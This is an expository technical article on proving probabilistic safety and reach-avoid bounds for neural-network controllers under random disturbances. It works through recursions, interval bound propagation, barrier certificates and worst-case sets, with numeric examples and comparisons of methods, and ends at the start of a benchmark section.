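# Stochastic reachability and probabilistic reach-avoid guarantees for neural controllers

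## Neural feedback loops with random disturbances and the probability to be proved

Stochastic reachability is the study of how likely a randomly disturbed system is to enter a given set of states. It belongs to control theory and to formal verification, the part of computer science that tries to prove how a system behaves, whereas testing only gives evidence. The system is typically a machine such as a drone, a vehicle or a heating plant. Its controller measures the state at regular intervals and picks an action, while wind, friction or faulty readings push the machine off its predicted course. Because these disturbances are random, the question of whether the machine ever enters a dangerous region is answered with a probability, rather than the yes or no that a model without randomness would give.

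The discrete-time theory dates largely from 2008 to 2010. *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008) showed how to compute the probability that a system stays inside a safe region. *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems* (Summers and Lygeros, 2010) added a target that the system must reach. Neural networks were introduced as controllers later, mostly through reinforcement learning, in which a network learns a control rule by trial and reward. Most such algorithms optimise expected performance and take no account of safety constraints (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022, *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*), so safety has to be proved separately.

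### The loop

The model common to nearly all of this work is one equation:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k)), w(k))

The state x(k) at step k is a list of real numbers, such as positions and speeds. The policy π is the neural network, which maps the state to an action. The function f describes the plant, the physical system under control. The disturbance w(k) is a random input with a known distribution. The plant and the policy together form the closed loop.

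The standard assumption is that the disturbances at different steps are independent and share one distribution. Abate and colleagues illustrate why this is useful with a model of heated rooms, where each room's next temperature depends on the present temperatures, the heater and a Gaussian noise term. If the noise is independent from step to step, the distribution of the next state depends only on the present state and action. This remains true if the noise is correlated between rooms, which only changes the covariance matrix, but not if it is correlated over time, because the past would then provide extra information about the next step.

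Under this assumption the closed loop is a Markov process, meaning that its next state depends on the past only through the present state. Its transition kernel gives, for each state x and each set A, the probability that f(x, π(x), w) lands in A. When the noise is Gaussian and additive, the next state has a Gaussian distribution centred on the point the plant would have reached without noise. The network's output shifts that centre, while the disturbance determines the spread. The starting state and the kernel together determine the probability of every event on the trajectory.

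A policy could also choose its actions at random, but in principle this is not needed to maximize the probability of staying safe. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) prove in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* that, under mild continuity assumptions, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and time does as well as any other policy.

### Safety, reachability and reach-avoid

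The three events of interest are safety, reachability and reach-avoid, each defined over a horizon of N steps. Safety means that none of the states x(0), ..., x(N) lies in the unsafe set. Reachability means that at least one of them lies in the target set. Reach-avoid means that the trajectory enters the target set at some step j ≤ N and has not touched the unsafe set before then. If the horizon is unbounded, the trajectory may enter the target set after any number of steps.

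The probability of staying safe equals one minus the probability of reaching the unsafe set, so verifying safety is a reachability problem. Reach-avoid also reduces to reachability. *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2024) does this by freezing the state as soon as it enters the target or leaves the safe set. The frozen system ends up in the target exactly when the original system reaches it without first leaving the safe set. The reach-avoid specification does not restrict what happens after arrival, so a drone that touches its landing zone and then drifts into a wall still satisfies it.

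A guarantee usually has to hold for every starting state in a region, so the number to prove is the lowest reach-avoid probability over that region.

### The exact backward recursion

For a finite horizon, an exact formula for the reach-avoid probability exists. Write V_k(x) for the probability of success when the state at step k is x and N − k steps remain. At the final step, V_N(x) is 1 on the target set and 0 everywhere else. At every earlier step:

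- V_k(x) = 1 if x is in the target set;
- V_k(x) = 0 if x is in the unsafe set;
- V_k(x) = E[V_{k+1}(x(k+1)) | x(k) = x] otherwise, where E is the average over the disturbance.

Working backwards from N to 0 gives V_0(x), the reach-avoid probability from x. Abate and colleagues proved the corresponding recursions for staying safe and for hitting the unsafe set, and showed that the two probabilities always add up to one. *A Stochastic Games Framework for Verification and Control* (Ding, Kamgarpour and colleagues, 2012) restates the reach-avoid recursion of Summers and Lygeros and extends it to an adversary who picks some of the inputs. The reach-avoid derivation splits success by when the trajectory first reaches the target: at step 0, at step 1 after one safe step outside it, at step 2 after two, and so on. These cases exclude one another, so their probabilities add, and the recursion computes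 the sum one step at a time.

In a toy example, a system moves along a corridor of four cells, where cell 0 is unsafe and cell 3 is the target. From cell 1 or 2, it moves one cell right with probability 0.8 and one cell left with probability 0.2.

| Steps left | Success from cell 1 | Success from cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.928 |
| 4 | 0.742 | 0.928 |
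| no limit | 0.762 | 0.952 |

With three steps left, for instance, the value at cell 2 is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.928. Solving v₁ = 0.8 v₂ and v₂ = 0.8 + 0.2 v₁ gives the bottom row.

### Removing the time limit

Safety and reach-avoid behave very differently without a time limit. If a loop stays safe with probability 0.999 at each step, the probability that it stays safe throughout is about 0.37 over 1,000 steps and about 0.00005 over 10,000. Gaussian noise added to a loop with a bounded safe set always produces this decay, because the noise can push the system out of the set from any state within it. Laurenti and Lahijanian give the general rule that either the safe set contains a region the system never leaves, or the probability of staying safe forever is zero. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) gives a precise version for closed and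 bounded safe sets. The probability of staying safe forever is zero from every state in the set if and only if the set contains no absorbing set, which is a region that the system has zero probability of leaving. The survey lists computing absorbing sets as an open problem.

Reach-avoid does not have this problem because a run ends when it reaches the target. In the corridor, the probability of success from cell 1 is 0.762 with no limit on the number of steps. Proofs are still harder than in the finite case. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (Tkachev and Abate, 2012) shows that a bound on the one-step error does not in general extend to an infinite horizon. A method that replaces the true kernel with a close approximation may therefore be accurate over fifty steps but useless when the number of steps is unlimited.

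### Why nobody can solve the recursion exactly

Unlike the four-state corridor, a real loop has a continuum of states, so the recursion requires an average at each of uncountably many points. The last step is still manageable because, with added Gaussian noise, V_{N−1}(x) is the mass of a Gaussian distribution over the target set, which a computer can evaluate at any single x. One step earlier, the computer must integrate V_{N−1}, which contains the neural network, over all next states. This integral has no closed form in general, and each further step nests the network once more. According to Laurenti and Lahijanian, exact computation is generally intractable even for simple linear systems.

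The network adds its own difficulty. Most of these networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) recall that deciding whether a network violates a given input-output property at even one point is NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. They prove that counting the violating inputs is #P-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for counting problems. In their two-input example, 8,951 of 10,201 grid points violate the property, a rate of 87.7%. Their exact method already fails on moderately large networks, even for a single pass through the network with no plant or noise. The violation rate also differs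 from the failure probability of a closed loop, because the loop visits some states often and others rarely.

So every practical method computes a bound. A barrier certificate replaces V with a simpler function, and an abstraction such as an interval Markov decision process replaces the continuous state space with a finite set of cells. Both approaches require knowing what the network can output over a whole region of states.

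### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation takes the least computation of the methods for bounding a network's outputs over a set of inputs. Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used it to train image classifiers that resist small changes to their input, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still places it at the core of all recent leading methods for such training. The method encloses the inputs in a box, with one interval per coordinate, and propagates the box through the network layer by layer. A linear layer with weights W and offsets b turns a box with centre μ and radius r into a box with centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to the two ends of each interval gives the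 new interval.

Take a policy with one input and two ReLU neurons:

u = 1 + ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(2x + 1)

This controller is equivalent to familiar saturated linear feedback, with u = −2x near zero and limits at −1 and +1. For states x between 0 and 1, the true range of the action is [−1, 0].

The input box has centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. Before the ReLU, the first neuron has centre 0 and radius 1, which gives the interval [−1, 1], and the second has centre 2 and radius 1, which gives [1, 3]. The first neuron is unstable, meaning that its interval straddles zero, so it may be on or off. After the ReLU, the intervals are [0, 1] and [1, 3]. The action therefore lies between 1 + 0 − 3 = −2 and 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

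The interval [−2, 1] contains the true range but is three times as wide, and it includes actions that push the state the wrong way. It is too wide because box arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent. It pairs the first neuron's value at x = 1 with the second neuron's value at x = 0, although both neurons receive the same x. Splitting the input region into smaller boxes tightens the bound. Two halves give [−1, 0] and [−2, 0], and four quarters together give [−1.5, 0]. In one dimension the extra boxes add little computation. With d state variables, halving every side multiplies the number of boxes by 2 to the power d, which is one reason many published benchmarks have only a few state variables.

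### What makes a bound sound

A lower bound on the success probability is sound if, under the stated model, it is at most the true value for every starting state in the stated region. Likewise, an upper bound on the failure probability is sound if it is at least the true value for every such state.

The network above, placed in a small plant, shows how an interval for the action gives such a bound. Let the next state be x + u/2 + w, where w is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5, and consider the probability that this state lies between −1 and 1. For x in [0, 0.5], box arithmetic puts the action in [−1, 0], so the mean of the next state lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. The probability is lowest when the mean is at either end of that interval, where it is 0.83999. This lower bound is sound but loose. The true probability is 0.954, because the action is −2x, which cancels the state exactly and keeps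 the mean at 0. Rounding the result up to 0.84 would slightly overstate the proven bound, so careful tools round lower bounds down.

Lower bounds remain valid over many steps because the recursion is monotone, so a smaller function on the right-hand side gives a smaller average on the left. *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) uses this property. It divides the state space into cells and, working back from the final step, computes a lower bound on V_k that holds throughout each cell. The bounds loosen as the horizon grows, but they never exceed the true probability. Interpolation on an ordinary grid may give a more accurate estimate, but it doesn't prove a lower bound because its errors can fall on either side.

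Zero is always a sound lower bound on the probability of success, so a low certified bound is no evidence that a controller is dangerous. The method may have been too coarse to prove a higher one.

### Three things called "probability"

The 0.83999 above is a lower bound on a probability over the random noise. If the plant and the noise distribution are exactly as stated, then over many runs from a fixed state in that cell, at least about 84 in 100 next states will lie between −1 and 1.

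An engineer who simulates the loop 1,000 times from randomly drawn starting states and sees no failure can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 0.3%. The 95% means that if the failure probability were higher, 1,000 runs without a failure would occur less than one time in twenty. The bound applies to the average over the starting states as drawn, so it may miss a small region where failure is likely. Žikelić and colleagues object to methods that rely on such confidence at every step by finding, with probability 1 − δ, an action that is safe with probability 1 − ε. The statistical error accumulates from state to state, which makes these methods unsuitable for long horizons.

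A probability can also express belief about an unknown model, which differs from chance in the noise. Suppose an inspector is 95% sure that a drone's rotor is sound, and that the drone always crashes if the rotor is cracked and never crashes otherwise. The drone will then either complete every flight or crash every time, and the inspector doesn't know which. If the 95% instead described noise in each flight, the drone would crash about once in twenty flights. A Bayesian neural network, whose weights have a probability distribution instead of fixed values, brings uncertainty about the model into the plant model, and the resulting kernel averages over both noise and belief. Wicker and colleagues state that their bounds hold for one specific posterior, the distribution over weights after training on data, and that this posterior depends on the approximation used to compute it. A different approximation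 gives a different kernel, so the bound must be recomputed.

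## A one-dimensional loop bounded by a barrier certificate and by a worst-case set

A loop with one state variable and two neurons is simple enough that its true failure probability is known almost exactly. That makes it a good place to see how much a proof gives away. The plant is x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k), and the network is

u = 0.5 ReLU(−x) − 0.5 ReLU(x)

For positive x the term ReLU(−x) is zero, which leaves u = −0.5x. For negative x the term ReLU(x) is zero, and the action is again −0.5x. The closed loop is therefore

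x(k+1) = 0.5 x(k) + w(k)

The disturbances are independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The loop starts at 0, and it fails if |x| is 1 or more at any of the next 10 steps.

### The true failure probability

Each state is a weighted sum of past disturbances, x(k) = w(k−1) + 0.5 w(k−2) + 0.25 w(k−3) + ..., so it is Gaussian too. Its variance is 0.01 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + ...), which stays below 0.01334 at every step. The standard deviation therefore never exceeds 0.1155. A failure at any given step requires the state to be at least 8.66 standard deviations from its mean, which has a probability below 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁸.

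By the union bound, the probability of failing at least once during the run is at most the sum of the probabilities of failing at each step, whether or not the failures are independent. For ten steps this sum is below 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁷. The actual probabilities are smaller in the first few steps, because the variance has not yet built up, and they add up to 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. This is very close to the true probability of failure, since a run that has failed at one step has less than one chance in a million of being outside again at the next. It would take roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ simulated runs to see a single failure.

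This calculation works only because the closed loop is linear. The barrier method also covers networks that make the loop nonlinear, because its condition involves only one step of the dynamics.

### The barrier theorem

A stochastic barrier certificate is a function B of the state that satisfies three conditions for some number c ≥ 0:

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x;
- B(x) ≥ 1 for every x in the unsafe set;
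- E[B(x(k+1)) | x(k) = x] ≤ B(x) + c for every x outside the unsafe set.

If such a function exists, the probability of entering the unsafe set within N steps is at most B(x(0)) + cN. Informally, B measures how close the loop is to danger. If B starts low and tends to rise slowly, it is unlikely to reach 1 soon.

The proof rests on supermartingales. A supermartingale is a random sequence M(0), M(1), ... whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is no larger than its present value. A gambler's fortune in a fair or unfavourable game is the usual example. For a supermartingale that never goes negative, Jean Ville proved the following maximal inequality in 1939:

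P(M(k) ≥ λ for some k) ≤ M(0)/λ

A gambler who starts with 1 euro and cannot go into debt therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever holding 10 euros. To prove the inequality, suppose the gambler stops on reaching λ or after N rounds, whichever comes first. Stopping early cannot make an unfavourable game favourable, so the expected fortune on stopping is at most M(0). It is also at least λ times the probability of having reached λ, because the fortune is never negative otherwise. Dividing by λ gives the inequality for N rounds, and letting N go to infinity gives it for all time.

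The barrier function itself need not be a supermartingale, because it may grow by c at each step. The remedy is to pay for all the growth in advance. Freeze the state as soon as it enters the unsafe set, and define

M(k) = B(x(k)) + (N − k)c

While the loop is still safe, B grows by at most c in expectation and the other term shrinks by exactly c, so M does not grow in expectation. After freezing, B stays the same and M can only shrink. M is also non-negative up to step N, so it is a non-negative supermartingale that starts at B(x(0)) + cN. If the loop enters the unsafe set by step N, then B is at least 1 there, and so is M. The maximal inequality with λ = 1 completes the proof. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) uses the same decreasing term in its derivation from Ville's inequality.

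Using this inequality for control systems goes back to Harold Kushner. For systems driven by continuous white noise, his *Stochastic Stability and the Design of Feedback Controls* showed that the probability that a function V of the state ever reaches λ is at most V(x)/λ, provided that V does not grow in expectation. Prajna's *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* (2005) applied the inequality to an explicit unsafe set and gave a way to compute V. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, by Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas (2007), presented that method alongside its worst-case counterpart. Its stochastic theorem has c = 0 and covers unlimited time.

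With c = 0 the theorem is useless for this loop, because Gaussian noise is certain to drive the loop out of its safe set eventually, which forces B(0) ≥ 1. Steinhardt and Tedrake, in *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, note more generally that no useful supermartingale exists unless the noise dies away near the point where the controller holds the system. They therefore allow the barrier's expected value to grow and restrict the guarantee to a finite time. In their proof they also freeze the state on failure, but then apply Markov's inequality only at the last step. The inequality says that the probability of a non-negative quantity reaching a given threshold is at most its mean divided by that threshold.

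The theorem can also be read as a way to bound the exact recursion of the previous section without computing it. Let F_n(x) be the probability of failing within n steps from x. F_0 is 1 on the unsafe set and 0 elsewhere, so it is at most B. If F_n is at most B + cn, then averaging over one more step shows that F_{n+1} is at most B + c(n+1), so the bound holds for every n. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) proves a version of the theorem in this way.

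### Three barriers for the same loop

The bound depends heavily on the choice of B. A straight line cannot work, as Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, point out, because it goes negative somewhere unless it is constant. The simplest candidate is B(x) = x², which is 0 at the start and at least 1 wherever the loop has failed. One step later its average is

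E[(0.5x + w)²] = 0.25x² + 0.01

The growth is 0.01 − 0.75x², which is largest at x = 0, so c = 0.01. Over 10 steps the failure probability is at most 0 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.1.

This bound is valid but too high by a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁵. Part of the gap arises because the theorem adds 0.01 at every step, the largest expected growth of x² anywhere in the safe set, even though x² falls on average once |x| exceeds about 0.115. A larger part comes from the shape of x², which is already 0.25 at x = 0.5, although failure from there is extremely unlikely.

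A steeper function stays low over a wider range of x. For B(x) = x⁴, the expected value after one step is 0.0625x⁴ + 0.015x² + 0.0003. The expected increase is largest at x² = 0.008, where it is 0.00036, so the ten-step bound drops to 0.0036. Kushner tightened his bounds in a similar way, by raising V to the highest power that still did not grow in expectation.

An exponential is steeper still. Take B(x) = exp(30(x² − 1)), which equals 1 at |x| = 1. For Gaussian noise with variance s² the average has a closed form, valid as long as 2as² is below 1:

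E[exp(a(m + w)²)] = exp(am²/(1 − 2as²)) / √(1 − 2as²)

With a = 30, m = 0.5x and s² = 0.01, 1 − 2as² is 0.4, and the average of exp(30x²) after one step is 1.581 exp(18.75x²). The increase, 1.581 exp(18.75x²) − exp(30x²), is largest at x = 0, where it is 0.581. Multiplying by e⁻³⁰ gives c ≈ 5.44 × 10⁻¹⁴. Since B(0) = e⁻³⁰ ≈ 9.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, the ten-step bound B(0) + 10c is just under 6.4 × 10⁻¹³.

The constant 30 is a compromise. Raising it to 35 improves the bound to 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴, but at 37.5 the average of B doubles at each step from every state, so c rises to 1 and the bound is useless. From 50 upwards the average is infinite, because B grows faster than the Gaussian density decays. Steinhardt and Tedrake keep the exponent quadratic because a cubic or higher term would make the average infinite under Gaussian noise.

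For a set of starting states, the largest value of B on that set replaces B(x(0)), as in the theorem of *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018). If this loop starts anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, the exponential barrier gives a bound of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ and x² gives 0.35.

Over 1,000 steps the exponential bound rises to 5.5 × 10⁻¹¹, while the true value is about 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁵. The bound from x⁴ rises to 0.36, and the bound from x² would be 10, which is uninformative for a probability. A small change to the theorem keeps bounds from exceeding 1. With h = 1 − B, if the average of h after one step is at least αh for some α between 0 and 1, the failure probability is at most 1 − h(x(0))α^N. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* also derives this form from Ville's inequality. For B = x² the condition holds with α = 0.99, which gives 0.0957 over 10 steps and 0.99996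 over 1,000. The bound over 1,000 steps is hardly more useful than the earlier 10. Steinhardt and Tedrake credit Kushner with this exponential form and say that it has the correct long-run behaviour. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) builds on Kushner's condition, in which the permitted growth depends on the state, and reports tighter bounds in practice than an earlier method based on constant growth.

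In *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems*, Xue, Ong and colleagues (2025) note that barriers of this type typically give only a lower bound on the probability of safety. An upper bound requires a different certificate, which they obtain by reversing the inequalities.

### A worst-case set

A worst-case guarantee proves that no disturbance within given limits can cause a failure, but Gaussian noise is unbounded. A single disturbance of 1 or more makes this loop fail at its first step. Because that has a positive probability (about 1.5 × 10⁻²³), no worst-case guarantee exists for the model as stated. Prajna warns that worst-case analysis of a stochastic system usually gives the result "not safe" for this reason.

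The picture changes if every disturbance is smaller than 0.5 in size. From any state with |x| < 1, the next state satisfies

|x(k+1)| ≤ 0.5|x(k)| + |w(k)| < 0.5 + 0.5 = 1

so the loop never leaves the interval between −1 and 1. The interval is an invariant set, meaning that a trajectory that starts inside it stays inside. No average appears in the argument, and neither does the horizon. The disturbances may follow any pattern, including one chosen by an opponent who watches the state.

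The limit of 0.5 is close to the best possible. A constant disturbance of 0.6 takes the state from 0 to 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.05. A single disturbance of this size would not cause a failure from 0, but the loop carries over half of its last state at each step, so disturbances in the same direction accumulate.

The closed loop of a larger network cannot be worked out by eye, so a program has to bound the action over each region of states. Interval bound propagation over the whole interval [−1, 1] puts the action between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding that range to x as though the action did not depend on x gives [−1.5, 1.5] before any disturbance, and the proof fails. If the program cuts the interval into cells of width 0.1, the last cell, [0.9, 1], has actions in [−0.5, −0.45], so the state before the disturbance is at most 0.55. The program can then certify disturbances below 0.45, and finer cells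 bring the limit closer to 0.5. Prajna shows the same effect in a system with three state variables and a controller that switches on and off. As he refined the certificate over three rounds, the disturbance range he could prove safe for the same system widened from ±0.005 to ±0.625 and then to ±1.

### Truncating the noise

The worst-case set also bounds the failure probability under the original Gaussian noise. The loop can fail only if at least one disturbance has size 0.5 or more, which is at least five standard deviations and has probability about 5.73 × 10⁻⁷ at each step. By the union bound, the probability of failure within 10 steps is at most 5.8 × 10⁻⁶.

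This is about nine million times the bound from the exponential barrier. The method counts a run as a failure if any disturbance exceeds 0.5, although the loop normally recovers. From a state near 0, a disturbance of 0.5 moves the state to about 0.5, and the next step halves it. However, the method does not require the disturbances to be independent, because the union bound uses only the probability of a large disturbance at each step.

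If the steps are independent, a better-shaped set recovers most of the difference. When the sum of the squared disturbances over the run is below 0.75, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives x(k)² < (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + ...) × 0.75 = 1 at every step, so the loop cannot fail. For ten independent Gaussian disturbances, the sum reaches 0.75 with probability below 4.8 × 10⁻¹². This set allows one large disturbance as long as the others are small, which matches how independent noise behaves. It does not work for long runs, because the squares add up to about 10 on average over 1,000 steps.

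Some models truncate the Gaussian at ±0.5, treating larger disturbances as impossible. Under this model, the loop has a failure probability of exactly zero over any horizon. Truncation turns the probabilistic guarantee into a worst-case one, which holds only if the disturbance stays within ±0.5. That assumption may be correct if a physical stop limits the disturbance. If the cut was made for convenience, the zero is an artefact, and the bound should include the discarded probability, 5.73 × 10⁻⁷ per step.

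### What each guarantee assumes and how it ages

The table compares the bounds for the loop started at 0. The last column gives the number of steps after which the bound reaches 1 and stops being informative.

| Bound | What it assumes about the noise | 10 steps | 1,000 steps | Reaches 1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier x² | Mean 0 and variance at most 0.01, given the past | 0.1 | None | 100 steps |
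| Barrier x⁴ | Gaussian moments up to the fourth, given the past | 0.0036 | 0.36 | 2,778 steps |
| Barrier exp(30(x² − 1)) | Gaussian, given the past | 6.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 5.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.8 × 10¹³ steps |
| Worst-case set plus tail | Size 0.5 or more with probability at most 5.74 × 10⁻⁷ at each step | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 million steps |
| Worst-case set alone | Size always below 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Never |

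At ten steps per second, the bound from x² lasts 10 seconds, the bound from the worst-case set with its tail lasts about two days, and the bound from the exponential barrier lasts about 58,000 years. The true loop would run for hundreds of millions of years on average.

The barriers that give smaller bounds need a more detailed noise model. The calculation for x² used only the mean and variance of the noise, so its bound of 0.1 holds for any noise distribution with that mean and variance. The exponential barrier's bound of 6.4 × 10⁻¹³ depends on how fast the Gaussian tail falls at values far beyond those an engineer is likely to have measured, and heavier tails can make the barrier's average infinite. An engineer who trusts the variance but doubts the tail can therefore justify only the 0.1 bound.

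All the barrier bounds also require the average growth to stay below c whatever the earlier disturbances were. The disturbances need not be fully independent, but correlation over time can break this condition. In the extreme case where one Gaussian draw lasts for the whole run, each disturbance on its own has the same distribution as before, but the ten-step failure probability is about 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. This is nearly 900,000 times the exponential bound and is still below the 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ obtained from the worst-case set.

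Of the two methods, only the worst-case set gives a guarantee against an adversary by itself, because an opponent's pushes have no tail probabilities to add up. That guarantee fails if the opponent can push harder than the assumed limit. If part of the disturbance is random and part may be hostile, the barrier condition can cover both, provided the growth limit holds for every permitted push and the average is taken over the noise alone. For example, if an opponent who sees the state adds a push of up to 0.1 to the random disturbance at each step, the growth limit c for x² rises from 0.01 to 0.0234, and the bound over 10 steps rises from 0.1 to 0.234.

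## Computing barrier certificates for pendulum and vehicle benchmarks

For the one-dimensional loop, x² and similar, steeper functions were easy to guess as barriers. Barriers for a pendulum or a vehicle are rarely easy to guess, so a program has to search for them. It takes a family of functions with adjustable parameters, such as all polynomials of degree 4, and looks for the parameters that give the smallest failure bound η + cN, where η is the largest value of B on the starting set. Checking the barrier conditions is the hard part because they must hold at infinitely many states, and each family of functions needs its own method for checking them.

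### Sum-of-squares polynomials

Every barrier condition requires some function to be non-negative. Deciding this for a general polynomial is NP-hard, but a polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials is always non-negative. For example, in the one-dimensional loop with B = x⁴ and c = 0.00036, the growth condition requires x⁴ + c minus the expected next value of B to be non-negative. That expression equals 0.9375(x² − 0.008)², so the condition holds for every x.

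Some conditions apply only in part of the state space. The barrier x⁴ has to be at least 1 only where x² ≥ 1, and the identity

x⁴ − 1 = (x² − 1)² + 2(x² − 1)

proves it, because both terms on the right are non-negative there. The factor 2 is a multiplier. In larger problems the multipliers are themselves sum-of-squares polynomials, and the program has to find them along with B.

A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it equals zᵀQz, where z is a vector of monomials in the state variables and Q is a positive semidefinite matrix, meaning that vᵀQv ≥ 0 for every vector v. The expected next value of B depends linearly on the coefficients of B, and otherwise only on the plant and the moments of the noise. Finding B, the multipliers, η and c together is therefore a semidefinite program, a convex problem for which good solvers exist. The program grows quickly with the polynomial's degree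 and the number of variables, and a polynomial of degree 6 in six variables has 924 coefficients.

A ReLU network is not a polynomial, so Mazouz and colleagues divide the safe set into regions and bound the network's output in each region between two linear functions. The program treats the output as a free variable and requires the growth condition to hold for every value between the two functions. The problem stays convex, but the polynomials have twice as many variables.

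### Bernstein polynomials

Amorese and Lahijanian (2025), in *On Polynomial Stochastic Barrier Functions*, replaced the sum-of-squares test with a simpler one. Any polynomial of degree m is a linear combination of Bernstein polynomials, which are proportional to xˡ(1 − x)ᵐ⁻ˡ. On the interval from 0 to 1, these are non-negative and add up to 1, so the combination's value at any x is a weighted average of its coefficients and can't fall below the smallest one. If all the coefficients are non-negative, the polynomial is too. Requiring this gives linear inequalities, so the search becomes a linear program, which is generally easier to solve than a semidefinite one.

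The test can fail for a polynomial that is positive everywhere. For example, x² − x + 0.3 has a minimum of 0.05, but its Bernstein coefficients on [0, 1] are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.3. Splitting the interval in half fixes this. The coefficients are then 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05 on the left half and the same in reverse order on the right, which proves that the minimum is 0.05.

Sum-of-squares multipliers outperformed Bernstein bounds when Amorese and Lahijanian tested both methods on the loop 0.5x + w in two and three dimensions, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each coordinate. In theory Bernstein bounds should do better, because their error shrinks in proportion to the number of cuts per side, while the known rate for sum-of-squares multipliers is only logarithmic. The table gives the best safety probability that each method certified within 8 GB of memory.

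| Problem | Bernstein | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions, no obstacles | 0.997 in 68 s | 0.998 in 1.9 s |
| Two dimensions, two obstacles | 0.176 in 101 s | 0.412 in 14.5 s |
| Three dimensions, no obstacles | 0.732 in 18 s | 0.997 in 37 s |
| Three dimensions, two obstacles | 0 | 0.298 in 91 s |

The linear programs are simple but large. The one that gave the best Bernstein result in three dimensions had about 216,000 inequalities and 86 unknowns, and the next larger program ran out of memory.

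### Piecewise-constant functions

The barrier theorem does not require B to be continuous, so B can take a single value in each cell of a grid. For the one-dimensional loop, we divide the safe interval into three cells by cutting it at −0.5 and 0.5. We set B to 0 in the middle cell, b in the two outer cells and 1 outside the safe set. From the middle cell, the next state lies in an outer cell with probability at most 0.00621 and outside the safe set with probability at most 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴. From an outer cell, the corresponding bounds are 0.5 and 2.87 × 10⁻⁷.

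With b = 5.74 × 10⁻⁷, B does not grow on average from an outer cell, and it grows by at most 3.57 × 10⁻⁹ on average from the middle cell. The ten-step failure bound is therefore 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ for every starting state between −0.5 and 0.5. For the same starting states, the bound was 0.35 with the barrier x² and 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ with the exponential barrier. The three-cell barrier is thus far better than x², and it does not need the Gaussian integral that the exponential barrier relied on.

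The probability of moving from one cell to another generally depends on where in the first cell the state lies, so it can only be bounded by an interval. The growth condition must hold for the worst combination of probabilities that lie in their intervals and add up to 1. Linear programming duality turns this requirement into one large linear program. A second approach alternates between two smaller programs, one that proposes a barrier and one that searches for transition probabilities that violate its guarantee. A third option, gradient descent, may not reach the best barrier, but its bound is still sound for the barrier it returns.

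### Neural networks as barriers

Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, were the first to use a neural network as a barrier to bound the probability that a stochastic system stays safe. Their barrier has three hidden layers of 128 neurons. The training loss adds violations of the barrier conditions to the failure bound η + cN, and both terms cover small boxes around the sample points, not just the points themselves. The failure bound dominates the loss early in training, and the weight then shifts towards satisfying the conditions.

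Training does not prove that the certificate is valid, so a separate step verifies it. This step divides the state space into boxes and uses CROWN, a method that works backwards through the layers, to bound the barrier network in each box between two linear functions. It also divides the range of the noise into pieces. Within each piece, the upper bound on the next value of B is linear in the noise, so computing its average requires only the probability of that piece and the mean of the noise over it. Linear programs then give η and c. A branch-and-bound procedure repeatedly splits the boxes that could still determine the result and discards the rest.

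Mathiesen and colleagues compared neural barriers with sum-of-squares barriers of degree up to 15 on three systems. On a linear system, both methods certified a safety probability above 0.999. On a two-dimensional polynomial system, the neural barrier certified 0.992, compared with 0.681 for the best sum-of-squares barrier. On the hardest system, a simple vehicle model with three state variables called a Dubins car, the neural barrier certified 0.870, while the sum-of-squares program failed to compute a barrier. Training and verifying the network took a few hours for each system, while sum-of-squares took minutes for the linear one.

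Mathiesen and colleagues set B to 0 outside the modelled part of the state space to avoid bounding the network over an unbounded region. These certified bounds therefore cover only entry into the unsafe set within the modelled part, and exclude runs that leave the safe set by jumping out of the modelled part.

### The pendulum and the unicycle

*StochasticBarrier.jl* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) implements sum-of-squares and piecewise-constant barriers in one open-source toolbox and evaluates both on the same systems. All results are for ten steps, and every state outside the modelled region counts as unsafe.

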